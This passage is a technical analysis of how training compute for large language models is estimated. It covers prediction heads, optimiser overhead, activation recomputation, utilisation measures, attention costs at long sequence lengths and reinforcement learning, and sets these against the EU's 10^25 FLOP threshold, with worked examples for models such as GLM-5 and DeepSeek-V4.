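DeepSeek-V4 has one such head. In the Flash version, the output layer has 0.52 billion parameters, the joining matrix has 0.03 billion, and an average layer has about 0.29 billion active parameters. The head therefore adds as much computation as 0.85 billion parameters, or 6.5% of the 13 billion active parameters. In the Pro version, the head adds as much as about 1.8 billion parameters, or 3.7% of the 49 billion active parameters.

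The published parameter count for the Flash version does not appear to include the head. Each layer has 257 feed-forward blocks, or experts, with 25.2 million parameters each. Across 43 layers, the experts total 278 billion parameters, which leaves 6 billion of the published 284 billion for everything else. If the head has a layer of the same kind, counting it would bring the experts alone to 284.6 billion, more than the published total. Applying 6ND to the published number therefore probably leaves out the whole head.

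DeepSeek gave the head's prediction error a weight of 0.3 for most of the training and 0.1 near the end. These weights reduce the head's influence on the parameters, but not the number of operations it requires.

The way developers train the heads can also change the amount of compute slightly. Teoh discusses training a head to match the main model's predictions instead of the actual text. The most direct method needs both the head's and the main model's scores for every vocabulary entry, which takes a lot of memory. A program that avoids storing them would have to calculate the main model's scores again, adding another 2·d·V of compute per token. Teoh's own method gets the same effect from gradients that the software already calculates, with no measurable overhead.

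### Normalisation, nonlinearities and residual additions

The remaining operations in a transformer handle each number in a vector separately, so their cost grows with d, whereas the cost of the matrix products grows with d². We can get a generous estimate for one gated layer in the forward pass:

| Operation | FLOP per token and layer |
|---|---|
| Two normalisation steps, at 4 FLOP per number | 8·d |
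| Two residual additions, which add a block's result to its input | 2·d |
| Multiplying the two halves of the gate | 4·d |
| Nonlinear function, at 10 FLOP per number | 40·d |
| Total | 54·d |

The matrix products in the same layer take 32·d² operations. The small operations therefore add about 1.7 ÷ d, which is 0.04% for a width of 4,096 and 0.17% for a width of 1,024. The backward pass increases both counts by a similar factor. Even if the allowance for the nonlinear function is several times too low, the small operations still add well under 1%.

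Some new designs replace the residual addition with a more complex operation. DeepSeek-V4 carries four parallel copies of each token's vector between layers and mixes them with weights that it calculates for each token. Based on the published dimensions, this takes about 500·d FLOP per layer in the forward pass, or around 0.4% of the computation in the Flash version.

### Updating the parameters

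The compute per token needed to update the parameters depends on the batch size and on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into new parameter values.

Adam, long the standard optimizer, updates each parameter separately and needs fewer than 20 FLOP for each. In a dense model, this increases the 6ND estimate by a fraction of less than 20 ÷ (6 × batch size in tokens). With Kaplan's batches of about 524,000 tokens, the increase is less than 0.001%.

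Muon is a newer optimiser that developers have used for models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-5. It handles each matrix as a whole and multiplies it repeatedly by itself and its transpose, a procedure called Newton-Schulz iteration. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, which proposes a faster version, gives the cost of the usual procedure for a matrix with n rows and m columns, where n is the smaller number, as

T × (4·m·n² + 2·n³) FLOP

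T is the number of iterations, usually five. Dividing by the m·n parameters gives T·n·(4 + 2n/m) FLOP per parameter, which can exceed 100,000, compared with 20 for Adam.

DeepSeek used ten iterations for its V4 models. The experts hold nearly all the parameters, and the sizes of their matrices are public, so we can estimate the cost:

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Expert parameters | 278 billion | 1.55 trillion |
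| Muon FLOP per parameter and update | 102,000 | 149,000 |
| Largest batch, in tokens | 75.5 million | 94.4 million |
| Muon FLOP per token | 0.38 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Share of 6 × active parameters | 0.5% | 0.8% |

For a dense model with the same matrices and batch size as the Flash version, the share would be about 0.02%. It is higher in a mixture-of-experts model because each update changes every expert, while each token uses only a few of them. The figures in the table are somewhat low because DeepSeek started training with smaller batches and calculated some updates several times on different chips to save memory.

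NVIDIA measured a larger share for Muon than DeepSeek did. In a benchmark that trained Kimi K2 on 256 chips, each chip performed 1,029 trillion operations per second for the model and 51 trillion for Muon, an extra 5%. Muon also added 5% for a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters on eight chips. A benchmark on so few chips probably uses much smaller batches than a full training run, which would explain the difference from DeepSeek.

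Running time is a poor guide to the number of operations here. In NVIDIA's test with Kimi K2, switching from AdamW, a variant of Adam, to Muon slowed the model's computation by only 2%, although it increased the number of operations by 5%. *Gram Newton-Schulz* reports that Muon's iterations take between 2% and 17% of training time, depending on the setup, and *Spectral Allocation* (2026) measured 8.8% for a model with one billion parameters on a single chip. The number of operations also depends on the software. For matrices four times as long as they are wide, a faster version of the iterations needs 68% fewer operations than the usual procedure and gives the same result apart from rounding.

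## Does recomputing activations count as training compute?

Activation recomputation can raise the number of operations in a training run by about a third without changing the trained model, apart from rounding differences. The 6ND rule and the fuller formula both leave it out. An estimate based on chips and running time may include it without the developer noticing. The European Commission and an industry group exclude recomputation from training compute, while some researchers want developers to count all the compute they use.

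### Why software discards activations

The backward pass starts at the last layer, so it uses the first layer's activations last. Unless the software recomputes some activations, it has to hold every layer's activations in memory at once.

How To Scale Your Model estimates the memory for a batch of 4 million tokens in a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192. With about 20 vectors to keep per token and layer, and two bytes per number, the total is

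2 × 20 × (4 × 10^6) × 8,192 × 64 ≈ 84 × 10^12 bytes, or 84 terabytes

That would fill more than 1,000 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, before they hold a single parameter.

Attention scores and weights can take more memory than the rest of a layer's activations. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2022) puts the activations of one layer at 34·d + 5 × heads × T bytes per token. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with sequences of 2,048 tokens, the first term comes to 0.4 megabytes per token. The second term, which covers attention scores and weights, comes to 1 megabyte and doubles whenever the sequence length doubles.

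### Recomputing whole layers

The simplest way to save memory is to store only the vector that enters each layer. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the software runs that layer forward a second time, uses the recomputed activations to calculate the gradients, and then discards them. For GPT-3, this cuts the memory per token per layer from 1.4 megabytes to 0.025.

With recomputation, each matrix is used in four products per token: one in the forward pass, one in the rerun and one for each of the two gradients. This raises compute from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token, a 33% increase. The rerun makes up 25% of all the operations the chips perform.

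Narayanan and colleagues include the same extra pass in their formula. Without recomputation, a layer of the older design takes 72·d²·(1 + T/6d) operations per token, three times its forward pass. Their software recomputes whole layers, so they multiply the forward pass by four and get 96·d²·(1 + T/6d). The output layer still takes 6·d·V because the software does not rerun it. Applying this formula to a run without recomputation overestimates the compute for its layers by a third.

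### Recomputing only the attention step

Korthikanti and colleagues proposed selective recomputation, which stores most activations and recomputes only those that take up a lot of memory but need few operations to recreate. They chose to recompute the query-key comparison and the weighted sum over the values. For GPT-3, this saves 70% of the activation memory.

This recomputation adds 4·d·T operations per token and layer, which is T/(18d) of the 72·d² operations for the matrices. The first version of *Reducing Activation Recomputation* gave this fraction as T/(6d), which is three times too large. The supplement to the published version (2023) corrects the formula, but the main text still gives the old results of 2.7% for GPT-3 and 1.6% for a model with 530 billion parameters. The corrected formula gives 0.9% and 0.6%.

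Running time increases by more than the number of operations. For one layer of a model with 22 billion parameters, Korthikanti and colleagues measured:

| What the software recomputes | Time per layer | Extra time | Extra operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.6 ms | | |
| Attention step | 20.9 ms | 7% | about 2% |
| Whole layer | 27.2 ms | 39% | 33% |

Recomputing whole layers adds more than 33% extra time because the software overlapped part of the backward pass with communication between chips. This shortened the backward pass, so an extra forward pass added a larger percentage to the total time. In models with 530 billion parameters or more, the extra time was 36% for recomputing whole layers and 2% for selective recomputation combined with a better way of dividing activations among chips.

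### Recomputation inside FlashAttention

Most current attention software recomputes some activations even when the developer has not asked for it. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a program that works through the table of attention scores in small blocks and never writes the whole table to the chip's main memory. The program therefore has to calculate the scores again from the queries and keys for the backward pass.

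Recomputation adds one matrix product to the attention calculation. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) counts two products in the forward pass and five in the backward pass, instead of the usual four. The attention term per token and layer therefore rises from 12·A·T to 14·A·T by the full count, and from 6·A·T to 7·A·T by the causal count, which explains the higher figure in *MassAlloc Attention*.

In a test on attention in GPT-2, recomputation raised the number of operations by 13%, from 66.6 to 75.2 billion. The running time still fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, because the chip moved only 4.4 gigabytes to and from its main memory instead of 40.3.

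A developer can also recompute the attention step twice by accident. NVIDIA's *Activation Recompute*, a guide to its training software, lists selective recomputation of the attention step as the default for most recipes. If the attention program already recreates its scores, this default makes the run perform two products in the forward pass, two in the rerun and five in the backward pass, or 18·A·T by the full count. NVIDIA's *Activation Recomputation*, a guide to a related tool, advises users of such programs to test whether they need the setting.

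### How the costs change with sequence length

Rerunning whole layers adds about a third more compute at any sequence length T, because it repeats both the matrix multiplications and the attention step. Selective recomputation repeats only the attention step, so the compute it adds grows with T. The table shows the compute each method adds for a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, using the causal count. Percentages are relative to the model's operations without recomputation, including attention.

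| What the software recomputes | FLOP per parameter | Attention term per layer | Extra at 8,192 tokens | Extra at 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6·A·T | 0 | 0 |
| Scores only (FlashAttention) | 6 | 7·A·T | 0.7% | 7% |
| Attention step, without FlashAttention | 6 | 8·A·T | 1.3% | 13% |
| Attention step, with FlashAttention | 6 | 9·A·T | 2% | 20% |
| Whole layers, with FlashAttention | 8 | 9·A·T | 34% | 40% |

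For extremely long sequences, attention makes up nearly all of the computation, and the extra compute from recomputing the attention step approaches a third without FlashAttention and a half with it. FlashAttention's own recomputation never exceeds a sixth.

The published version of the NVIDIA paper says that selective recomputation takes more compute as sequence length T grows relative to model width d, but that it remains the best choice for any practical ratio. The sequences in the paper's models were no longer than a third of the width. Llama 3.1's sequences, at 131,072 tokens, are eight times its width. At that length, recomputing the attention step still takes much less compute than rerunning whole layers, but the amount is no longer negligible.

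### What developers do now

Many recent reports describe recomputing only some activations. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) estimates that rerunning whole layers adds about 33% overhead, and more for mixture-of-experts models because a rerun also repeats the exchange of data between the chips that hold the experts. It favours recomputing steps that take little compute, such as activation functions and normalisation.

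Some developers still rerun whole layers. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, lists full recomputation in its starting configuration, which used 2,016 chips and sequences of only about 4,000 tokens.

"Selective" recomputation can also add a fair amount of compute. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) reports that full recomputation slowed training by several tens of percent, so the developers instead recomputed the feed-forward layers and one of the attention projections. NVIDIA's guide puts the overhead of recomputing the feed-forward block at about 16% for Llama 3 70B, and that of recomputing normalisation at roughly zero. Two reports that both mention selective recomputation may therefore describe runs whose extra compute differs by a factor of ten or more.

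The amount of recomputation also depends on the chips' memory. *Memory-Efficient Expert Routing for Distributed MoE Training* (2026) describes software that measures free memory, ranks attention activations by how much computation storing them would save per unit of memory, and keeps as many as fit. The same model would therefore need fewer operations on chips with more memory. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that lets engineers choose what to recompute, from whole blocks to single operations, or set a memory budget.

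When sequences are very long, developers have a strong reason to avoid repeating compute-heavy operations. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports a test on 1,024 chips with sequences of 262,144 tokens. The software stored the results of these operations and recreated their large inputs only when the backward pass needed them. This shortened each training step by 6.9%.

### Two meanings of utilisation

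A developer can also estimate training compute from the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved, which engineers call utilisation. Korthikanti and colleagues distinguish two versions:

- Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) counts only the operations that the model itself requires. It leaves out recomputation.
- Hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU) counts all the operations that the chips perform, including recomputation.

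Their model with 530 billion parameters gives two totals for one run. On 2,240 A100 chips, each with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second, it reached an MFU of 42.1% while recomputing whole layers. The extra forward pass raises this to an HFU of about 56%. Suppose that the run lasts 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds:

- With MFU: 2,240 × (312 × 10^12) × (2.59 × 10^6) × 0.421 ≈ 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP
- With HFU: 2,240 × (312 × 10^12) × (2.59 × 10^6) × 0.56 ≈ 1.02 × 10^24 FLOP

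On ten times as many chips at the same utilisation, the totals would be 7.6 × 10^24 and 1.02 × 10^25, on opposite sides of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Selective recomputation and the better division of activations raised the MFU to 54.2%. The same training would then take about 23 days, and the chips would perform only 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The model's own operations would still total 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

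The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow estimates from chips and running time. They do not define "GPU utilisation", but their examples use 50%. A provider that uses HFU includes recomputation in its estimate, although the guidelines do not require it. In the example, the figure without recomputation is 25% below the figure with it, so the HFU figure falls within the 30% margin of error.

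A wrong guess at utilisation can distort a compute estimate more than recomputation does. The Ling-1T team started at a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of 16.9% and reached 31.4% after improving its software. Assuming 50% for the improved version would overestimate the model's operations by about 60%.

### The case for leaving recomputation out

*Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an organisation of major AI companies, recommends excluding recomputation on the grounds that the extra operations only save memory and do not make the model more capable. But it also accepts chip-days multiplied by peak speed as an estimate, and that method cannot separate recomputation from the rest. For the 30-day run above, it gives 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, 2.4 times the model's own operations.

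The argument about capability is sound. The software recreates the activations it discarded, so the gradients and final parameters are the same as if it had stored them. A threshold that serves as a proxy for capability should not give different results for two runs that produce the same model.

Recomputing activations can save time as well as memory, as it does in FlashAttention. *Min-cut optimal recomputation*, by developers of the PyTorch training software, describes a tool that automatically picks activations to recompute and reduces both memory use and running time. Narayanan and colleagues found that recomputation lowered the training speed of a model with 145 billion parameters by up to 33% at small batch sizes. But it also allowed larger batches, which let the model train at up to twice its fastest speed without recomputation.

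A developer could use the time saved to train on more tokens or longer sequences, which may well make the model more capable. But the fuller formula already counts the operations for those tokens, so this is not a reason to count recomputation as well.

The Commission's wording fits the Forum's reasoning but doesn't clearly cover FlashAttention. The Commission says that providers need not include recomputation "to save memory", and FlashAttention recomputes its scores to save time as well. This recomputation is at most a sixth of the attention term.

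The guidelines are also unclear about smaller models. The exclusion is on a list of items that providers may omit from cumulative training compute, the measure used for the systemic-risk threshold. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines define training compute as all compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Recomputed activations seem to meet that definition because they feed into the gradients, but the guidelines' formula, 6·P·D, leaves them out.

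### The case for counting it

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, recommend counting all the compute a developer uses on the way to the final system, whether or not it was necessary in theory. (This is Stephen Casper, not Jared Casper, who co-wrote the NVIDIA paper.) They point out that chips do many multiplications by zero during training, which still use compute. They argue that excluding recomputation, discarded versions of a model and some other items would let developers game the count.

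Their most detailed example is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. Leaving out the stronger model's training can hide many times more compute than the new model used. Leaving out recomputation hides much less. Rerunning whole layers accounts for 25% of the operations the chips perform, or 29% in the long-sequence example with FlashAttention. A developer could recompute more by storing fewer activations, but this would make training more expensive without reducing the count.

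A developer could still misreport the deduction. Suppose chip records show 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer recomputed only the attention step, the model's own operations might be 1.01 × 10^25. If it claimed to have recomputed whole layers, it would report 7.6 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. This is possible only if the estimate starts from chip records, because an estimate from the model's dimensions, token count and sequence lengths never includes recomputation.

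Counting recomputation would make a different kind of gaming possible. A developer just above a threshold could get below it by recomputing less or renting chips with more memory, while training the same model. In the example with ten times as many chips, the total would fall from 1.02 × 10^25 to 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer would also have to measure the operations on the chips, since some software automatically selects which activations to recompute.

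Excluding recomputation is therefore the better rule for estimates based on the model's design. The objection by Casper and colleagues is stronger for estimates based on chip-hours. The itemised reports they propose would let a regulator check which activations the developer recomputed and how much compute it deducted for them.

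## How large is the omission for models trained on long sequences now?

In recent large models with full attention, where every token attends to all earlier tokens in every layer, the attention term adds between 10% and about 64% to the 6ND figure by the full count, and half as much by the causal count. The mixture-of-experts models are at the upper end even though they train mostly on short sequences. A model's advertised context window is a poor guide to the size of the term, because few training tokens, and sometimes none, come in sequences that long.

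### Context window and training length

The context window is the longest input the developer says the finished model accepts. It can be longer than the longest pre-training sequence, because developers can adjust how a model encodes the position of each token. *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on a Chinese open model with a window of 128,000 tokens, gives 32,768 tokens as the longest pre-training sequence. The developers extended the window with YaRN, a method that rescales the position encoding. *TuringLLM* (2026) reports results at 256,000 and 512,000 tokens for a model trained on sequences of up to 131,072 tokens. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), the Qwen3 models reach four times their training length, also by adjusting the position encoding.

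Developers can also train a model on longer sequences than they test it on. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex's report on a Russian open model, describes a training stage at 262,144 tokens, but its long-context tests stop at 128,000.

The attention term for one token is proportional to the length of the sequence, so the total for a run depends on the mean training length, weighted by tokens. Take a gated model with a width of 8,192 and a feed-forward inner width of four times that, for which the ratio is T/8d by the full count. Suppose that it processes 90% of its tokens in sequences of 8,192 and 10% in sequences of 131,072:

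mean length = 0.9 × 8,192 + 0.1 × 131,072 = 20,480 tokens

The omission ratio is then 31% (20,480 ÷ 65,536) by the full count and 16% by the causal count. Using the longest length for the whole run would give 200% and 100%, and using the main length would give 12.5% and 6%.

The average length here should be taken over tokens rather than sequences. The long sequences in this example are 0.7% of all sequences, and the ordinary mean length is about 9,000 tokens, which would put the full-count ratio at 14%. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a model with a million-token window, shows how much the two averages can differ. In the long-context phase, every iteration used about 25 million tokens, either as 24 sequences of 1,048,576 tokens or as 6,144 sequences of 4,096. The long sequences were used in 92% of the iterations, so they contained 92% of the tokens but were only about 4% of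 the sequences.

### Sequence lengths in recent training runs

Most developers, like Meta with Llama 3, leave long sequences until near the end of pre-training to save computation, as *Olmo 3* (2025) explains. These long-sequence stages are usually small. The mid-training survey found budgets of 20 billion to 800 billion tokens, and Olmo 3 used 50 billion for its 7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion for its 32-billion-parameter model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found almost no improvement in quality after about 30 billion tokens of long-context training.

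Four reports give enough detail to calculate a mean. One of them, *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), describes a model with 16 billion parameters. *GLM-5* (2026) comes from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. The table uses nominal sequence lengths and does not adjust for document masks.

| Model | Main pre-training | Later stages | Tokens beyond the main length | Mean length |
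|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 15.9 trillion at 4,096 | 60 billion at 32,768 | 0.4% | 4,200 |
| Instella-MoE | 7.1 trillion at 4,096 | about 214 billion at 65,536 | 2.9% | 5,900 |
| GLM-5 | 27 trillion at 4,096 | 1 trillion at 32,768; 500 billion at 131,072; 50 billion at 202,752 | 5.4% | 7,700 |
| AliceAI 80B | 17.5 trillion at 8,192 | 50 billion at 32,768; 240 billion at 262,144; 280 billion at 131,072 | 3.2% | 13,500 |

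A few percent of the tokens can greatly raise the mean sequence length if they are processed in long sequences. For GLM-5, the later stages nearly double the mean. The AliceAI model processed only 1.3% of its tokens at a length of 262,144, but they account for a quarter of its mean. Only 12 of its 48 layers use full attention, so the fuller formula would need changes to apply to it. The Yandex team cut the length to 131,072 for the final stage, partly to save computation and partly because the longest agent transcripts more often contained noise and redundant steps.

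Long stages consist mostly of short documents. The survey found that developers typically mix 25–30% long data with 70–75% short data, and Olmo 3 used 34% long data. With a document mask, the effective length in these stages is therefore far below the nominal length. For example, if 30% of the tokens come from documents that fill a sequence of 131,072 tokens and 70% come from documents of 2,000 tokens, the effective length is 0.3 × 131,072 + 0.7 × 2,000, or about 40,700 tokens, which is 31% of the nominal length.

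Instella-MoE used a document mask in its long stages, so its true mean is lower than the table shows. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes four extension phases of 50 to 63 billion tokens each. It reports that, with masks between documents, training at 131,072 tokens took about as much compute as training at 65,536 tokens had for the previous version of the model.

Two recent Chinese model families depart from the pattern of training on short sequences and then briefly on longer ones. DeepSeek started both V4 models on sequences of 4,096 tokens and extended the length to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million. It trained the Flash version with dense attention for the first trillion tokens, then switched to sparse attention, which compares each token with only a selection of the others, when the length reached 64,000. This implies that about 31 of Flash's 32 trillion training tokens were in sequences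 of at least 64,000, so the nominal mean sequence length is above 60,000.

Full attention would hardly be practical on this schedule for a model with the Flash version's 43 layers, 64 heads of size 512 and 13 billion active parameters. At 65,536 tokens, the attention term would be 14 times the 6ND figure counting all token pairs, or 7 times counting only the pairs that causal attention uses. Neither figure includes any saving from DeepSeek's masks between samples.

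The other family is Kimi K3, the successor to K2. *Kimi K3* (Rots, 2026), an independent reimplementation of the published design, lists training lengths of 8,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million tokens, but not the share of tokens trained at each length. Only 24 of the model's 93 layers use a form of full attention.

### Why mixture-of-experts models have larger ratios

Dividing the attention term by 6ND gives a short formula for the omission ratio at any training length T:

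- full count: 2·L·A·T ÷ active parameters
- causal count: L·A·T ÷ active parameters

The ratio of attention compute to 6ND counts only active parameters, which exclude the experts not in use. The ratio is therefore larger for a mixture-of-experts model, because the denominator is small while attention compute stays the same, with every token still attending to all earlier tokens in every layer.

A dense gated layer with an inner width of 4d has 16d² parameters, including 4d² in the attention projections, and its full-count ratio is T/8d. If experts replace the feed-forward block and each token uses only 3d² of their parameters, the active parameters fall to 7d² and the ratio rises to T/3.5d, more than twice as high. If the experts used no parameters at all, only the projections would remain and the ratio would be T/2d. Reducing the feed-forward parameters that each token uses can therefore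 raise the ratio at most fourfold.

The design of the attention heads can make the omission larger still. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes MiniMax-M2, which has a width of 3,072 but 48 heads of size 128, so A is 6,144, twice the width. Like Llama 3.1 405B, the model also uses grouped-query attention, which lowers its parameter count.

The number of heads affects the attention term far more than it affects 6ND. Kimi K2 has 61 layers, like DeepSeek-V3, but 64 heads instead of 128. It has 32.6 billion active parameters and DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion, so its 6ND figure per token is 12% lower. Its attention term is 50% lower, because it has half as many heads of the same size. The Kimi team chose fewer heads to reduce the compute needed to run the finished model. At an input length of 128,000 tokens, 128 heads would have raised the FLOP needed by 83%, while lowering the prediction error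 by only 0.5% to 1.2% in the team's experiments.

### Five models with full attention

The next table applies the formula to five models. An asterisk marks an input that is assumed or inferred rather than published. The ratios compare the attention term with 6 × active parameters × tokens. They use nominal sequence lengths, so document masks would lower the ratios.

| Model | Layers (L) | Total head width (A) | Active parameters | Mean training length | Ratio, full count | Ratio, causal count |
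|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 405 billion | 10,300* | 10% | 5% |
| Kimi K2 | 61 | 10,000* | 32.6 billion | 4,200 | 16% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 | 20,000* | 37 billion | 4,096* | 27% | 14% |
| GLM-5 | 80 | 16,384* | 40 billion | 7,700 | 50% | 25% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 62 | 6,144 | 9.8 billion | 8,192* | 64% | 32% |

The inputs with asterisks have different origins:

- Llama 3.1 405B. The mean comes from the assumption that Meta divided its long-context tokens evenly among six lengths.
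- Kimi K2. The head width follows from the 83% figure. If doubling the heads adds 83% to the FLOP for a token at that length, the attention step must take about 320 billion FLOP, against 65 billion for the parameters. This gives an A of about 10,000. The calculation ignores the larger projections that extra heads would need. Allowing for them would bring A down to about 8,000 and the causal ratio to 6%.
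- DeepSeek-V3. The table takes heads of the same size as Kimi K2's, and a sequence length of 4,096.
- GLM-5. The developers give the size of each head, 256, and the table assumes 64 heads. The ratio changes in proportion to this number, so 48 heads would give 38% by the full count and 19% by the causal count.
- MiniMax-M2. The mean is the length of the main stage, and the long stages would raise it.

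The DeepSeek-V3 row can be checked against a measurement. DeepSeek reported chip speed in a training run both with and without the comparisons that the mask cancels. Those two figures imply about 94 trillion attention operations per second, counting the canceled comparisons, and 338 trillion other operations per second. Attention therefore adds 28% by the full count and 14% by the causal count, very close to the formula's results. The match also supports the head width inferred for Kimi K2, since the two models share a design.

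The MiniMax-M2 figure is a lower limit for a run without document masks. The developers trained on 19.9 trillion tokens, then on another 9.3 trillion while extending the sequence length from 8,192 to 32,768 and then to 196,608. The 9.3 trillion tokens included both short and long texts, and the report does not give a breakdown by length. Each 1% of the 29.2 trillion total tokens in sequences of 196,608 would add 15 percentage points to the full-count ratio and 7 to the causal ratio. The output layer would add another 6%, because the published number of active parameters matches the transformer layers alone.

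The developers of MiniMax-M2 kept full attention after testing versions in which some layers attend only to nearby tokens, which did significantly worse on tasks longer than 32,000 tokens. Full attention is therefore still a viable choice for a model with a long context window, although the developers expect methods that need less compute to matter more as windows grow.

Sequence length alone is a poor guide to whether 6ND is good enough. By the causal count, the attention term reaches 30% of the 6ND figure at about 7,700 tokens for MiniMax-M2, 9,200 for GLM-5, 16,000 for Kimi K2 and 59,000 for Llama 3.1 405B. A developer of a large dense model like Llama can ignore the term in ordinary pre-training. For the other three, which are mixture-of-experts models, the term is between 8% and 32% of 6ND before any long-context stage has had much effect.

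The dense model *Pangu Ultra* (2025) followed much the same schedule as Llama, with stages at 8,192, 32,768 and 131,072 tokens. Its ratio should be small for the same reason, unless a large share of its training tokens came in the last stage.

### A worked example: GLM-5

GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters in total, but only the 40 billion active ones count in the 6ND rule, which therefore gives 240 billion FLOP per token. The full-count attention term is

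12 × 80 × 16,384 × T ≈ 15.7 million × T FLOP per token

Multiplying both by the tokens in each stage gives the following totals, in units of 10^24 FLOP:

| Stage | Tokens | 6ND | Attention, full count | Attention, causal count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 27 trillion | 6.48 | 1.74 | 0.87 |
| 32,768 tokens | 1 trillion | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 131,072 tokens | 500 billion | 0.12 | 1.03 | 0.52 |
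| 202,752 tokens | 50 billion | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Total | 28.55 trillion | 6.85 | 3.45 | 1.72 |

The stage at 131,072 tokens accounts for 1.8% of the tokens and 30% of the attention operations. By the full count, the attention term in that stage is more than eight times the 6ND figure. The three later stages together account for about half of the run's attention operations.

Adding the columns gives 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP for 6ND alone, 8.6 × 10^24 with the causal count and 1.03 × 10^25 with the full count. Only the full count puts the run above the EU's 10^25 threshold. The causal count is the better estimate for current attention software.

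Several details could move that figure:

- Document masks. If the long stages had the mix of long and short documents described above, with a mask between them, the causal ratio would fall from 25% to about 17% and the total to 8.0 × 10^24.
- Extra predictions. GLM-5 learned to predict three further tokens, using one additional layer that the training software runs three times. Those passes add at least 4%, before counting their output layers, and would take the causal total from 8.6 to about 8.9 × 10^24.
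- Sparse attention. The developers switched to sparse attention after the last stage in the table and trained on another 20 billion tokens. At this scale the addition is negligible, less than 0.1% of the 6ND figure.

The stages in the table also exclude everything after pre-training, including reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning on long transcripts

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own training text by attempting tasks. Software scores each attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. In agentic tasks, such as fixing a bug in a large code base, an attempt is a long transcript in which the model's text alternates with file contents, test results and web pages. The GLM-5 developers raised the maximum sequence length to 202,752 tokens for the fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning, and MiniMax built its training software for long agent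 transcripts.

Such training has two costs for each token. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or 2 FLOP per active parameter, plus attention to everything before it. If the software keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens, a token at position t needs 4·L·A·t FLOP for the attention step. Averaged over a transcript of T tokens, this comes to 2·L·A·T. Learning from the transcript takes the usual forward and backward passes over the whole text. With N for active parameters and the causal count, the costs are:

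| Step | Parameters | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Generating or reading a token | 2·N | 2·L·A·T |
| Learning from a token | 6·N | 6·L·A·T |
| Both | 8·N | 8·L·A·T |

Text from a tool takes as much compute as text the model generates, because the model has to process it in a forward pass. The ratio between the two columns is also the same as in pre-training at length T. But 6ND, applied to the tokens the model is trained on, leaves out the generation step as well as the attention.

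For a model with the dimensions of MiniMax-M2 and a transcript of 100,000 tokens, generating takes 20 billion FLOP per token for the parameters and 76 billion for attention. Learning takes 59 billion for the parameters and 229 billion for attention. The total is 383 billion FLOP per token, 6.5 times the 59 billion that the 6ND rule gives. For answers of 4,000 tokens, the total would be about 1.5 times the 6ND figure, and most of the gap would come from generating.

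Whether this matters for the whole run depends on how many transcripts the developer uses. One million transcripts of 100,000 tokens would take 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2% of the 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP that the 6ND rule gives for MiniMax-M2's pre-training. Ten million would take 22%, but the 6ND rule would give only about 3%.

These are minimum figures for a developer that learns from every transcript once and generates it efficiently. In practice several things add to the generating cost:

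- Rereading. An agent transcript has many turns. If the software discards the stored keys and values between turns, the model has to read the transcript so far again each time. With 100 turns of 1,000 tokens, it would process about 5 million tokens instead of 100,000. Developers work hard to avoid this, and the GLM-5 team sends related requests to the same chips so that they can reuse stored results.
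- Drafted tokens. The main model spends FLOP on checking the extra prediction layer's drafts even when it rejects them. In a test with four drafting steps, GLM-5 accepted 2.76 tokens at a time on average.
- Compressed keys and values. GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 store keys and values in a compressed form to save memory. When GLM-5 generates text, each comparison uses vectors of 576 numbers instead of the 256 it uses in training, so the query-key step takes more than twice as many FLOP.
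- Teacher models. GLM-5's last training stage has the model imitate its own earlier versions on text that it generates. A teacher of the same size has to read every token, which raises the total from 8 to 10 FLOP per parameter per token and the attention term in proportion.
- Discarded attempts. Developers also generate transcripts as training examples and filter out the bad ones. The Kimi K2 team, for instance, kept only transcripts that met the criteria for their task. A rejected transcript costs the generating step but never reaches the learning step.

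Some techniques reduce the compute instead. MiniMax merges transcripts that begin with the same text into a tree, so that the training software does not process that text repeatedly. Models with sparse attention, including GLM-5 by the time of its reinforcement learning, need far fewer comparisons than the table gives.

### Closed frontier models

Developers of the leading closed models do not publish the numbers of layers, heads, active parameters and training tokens used in the formula. The context window is usually public, but it sets only a very loose upper limit on the omission. For a dense gated model with a width of 16,384, training entirely on sequences of a million tokens would give a ratio of 800% by the full count and 400% by the causal count. Probably no developer has trained a full-attention model this way. The lower limit is close to zero, because a developer can use short sequences,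 forms of attention that take less compute, or both.

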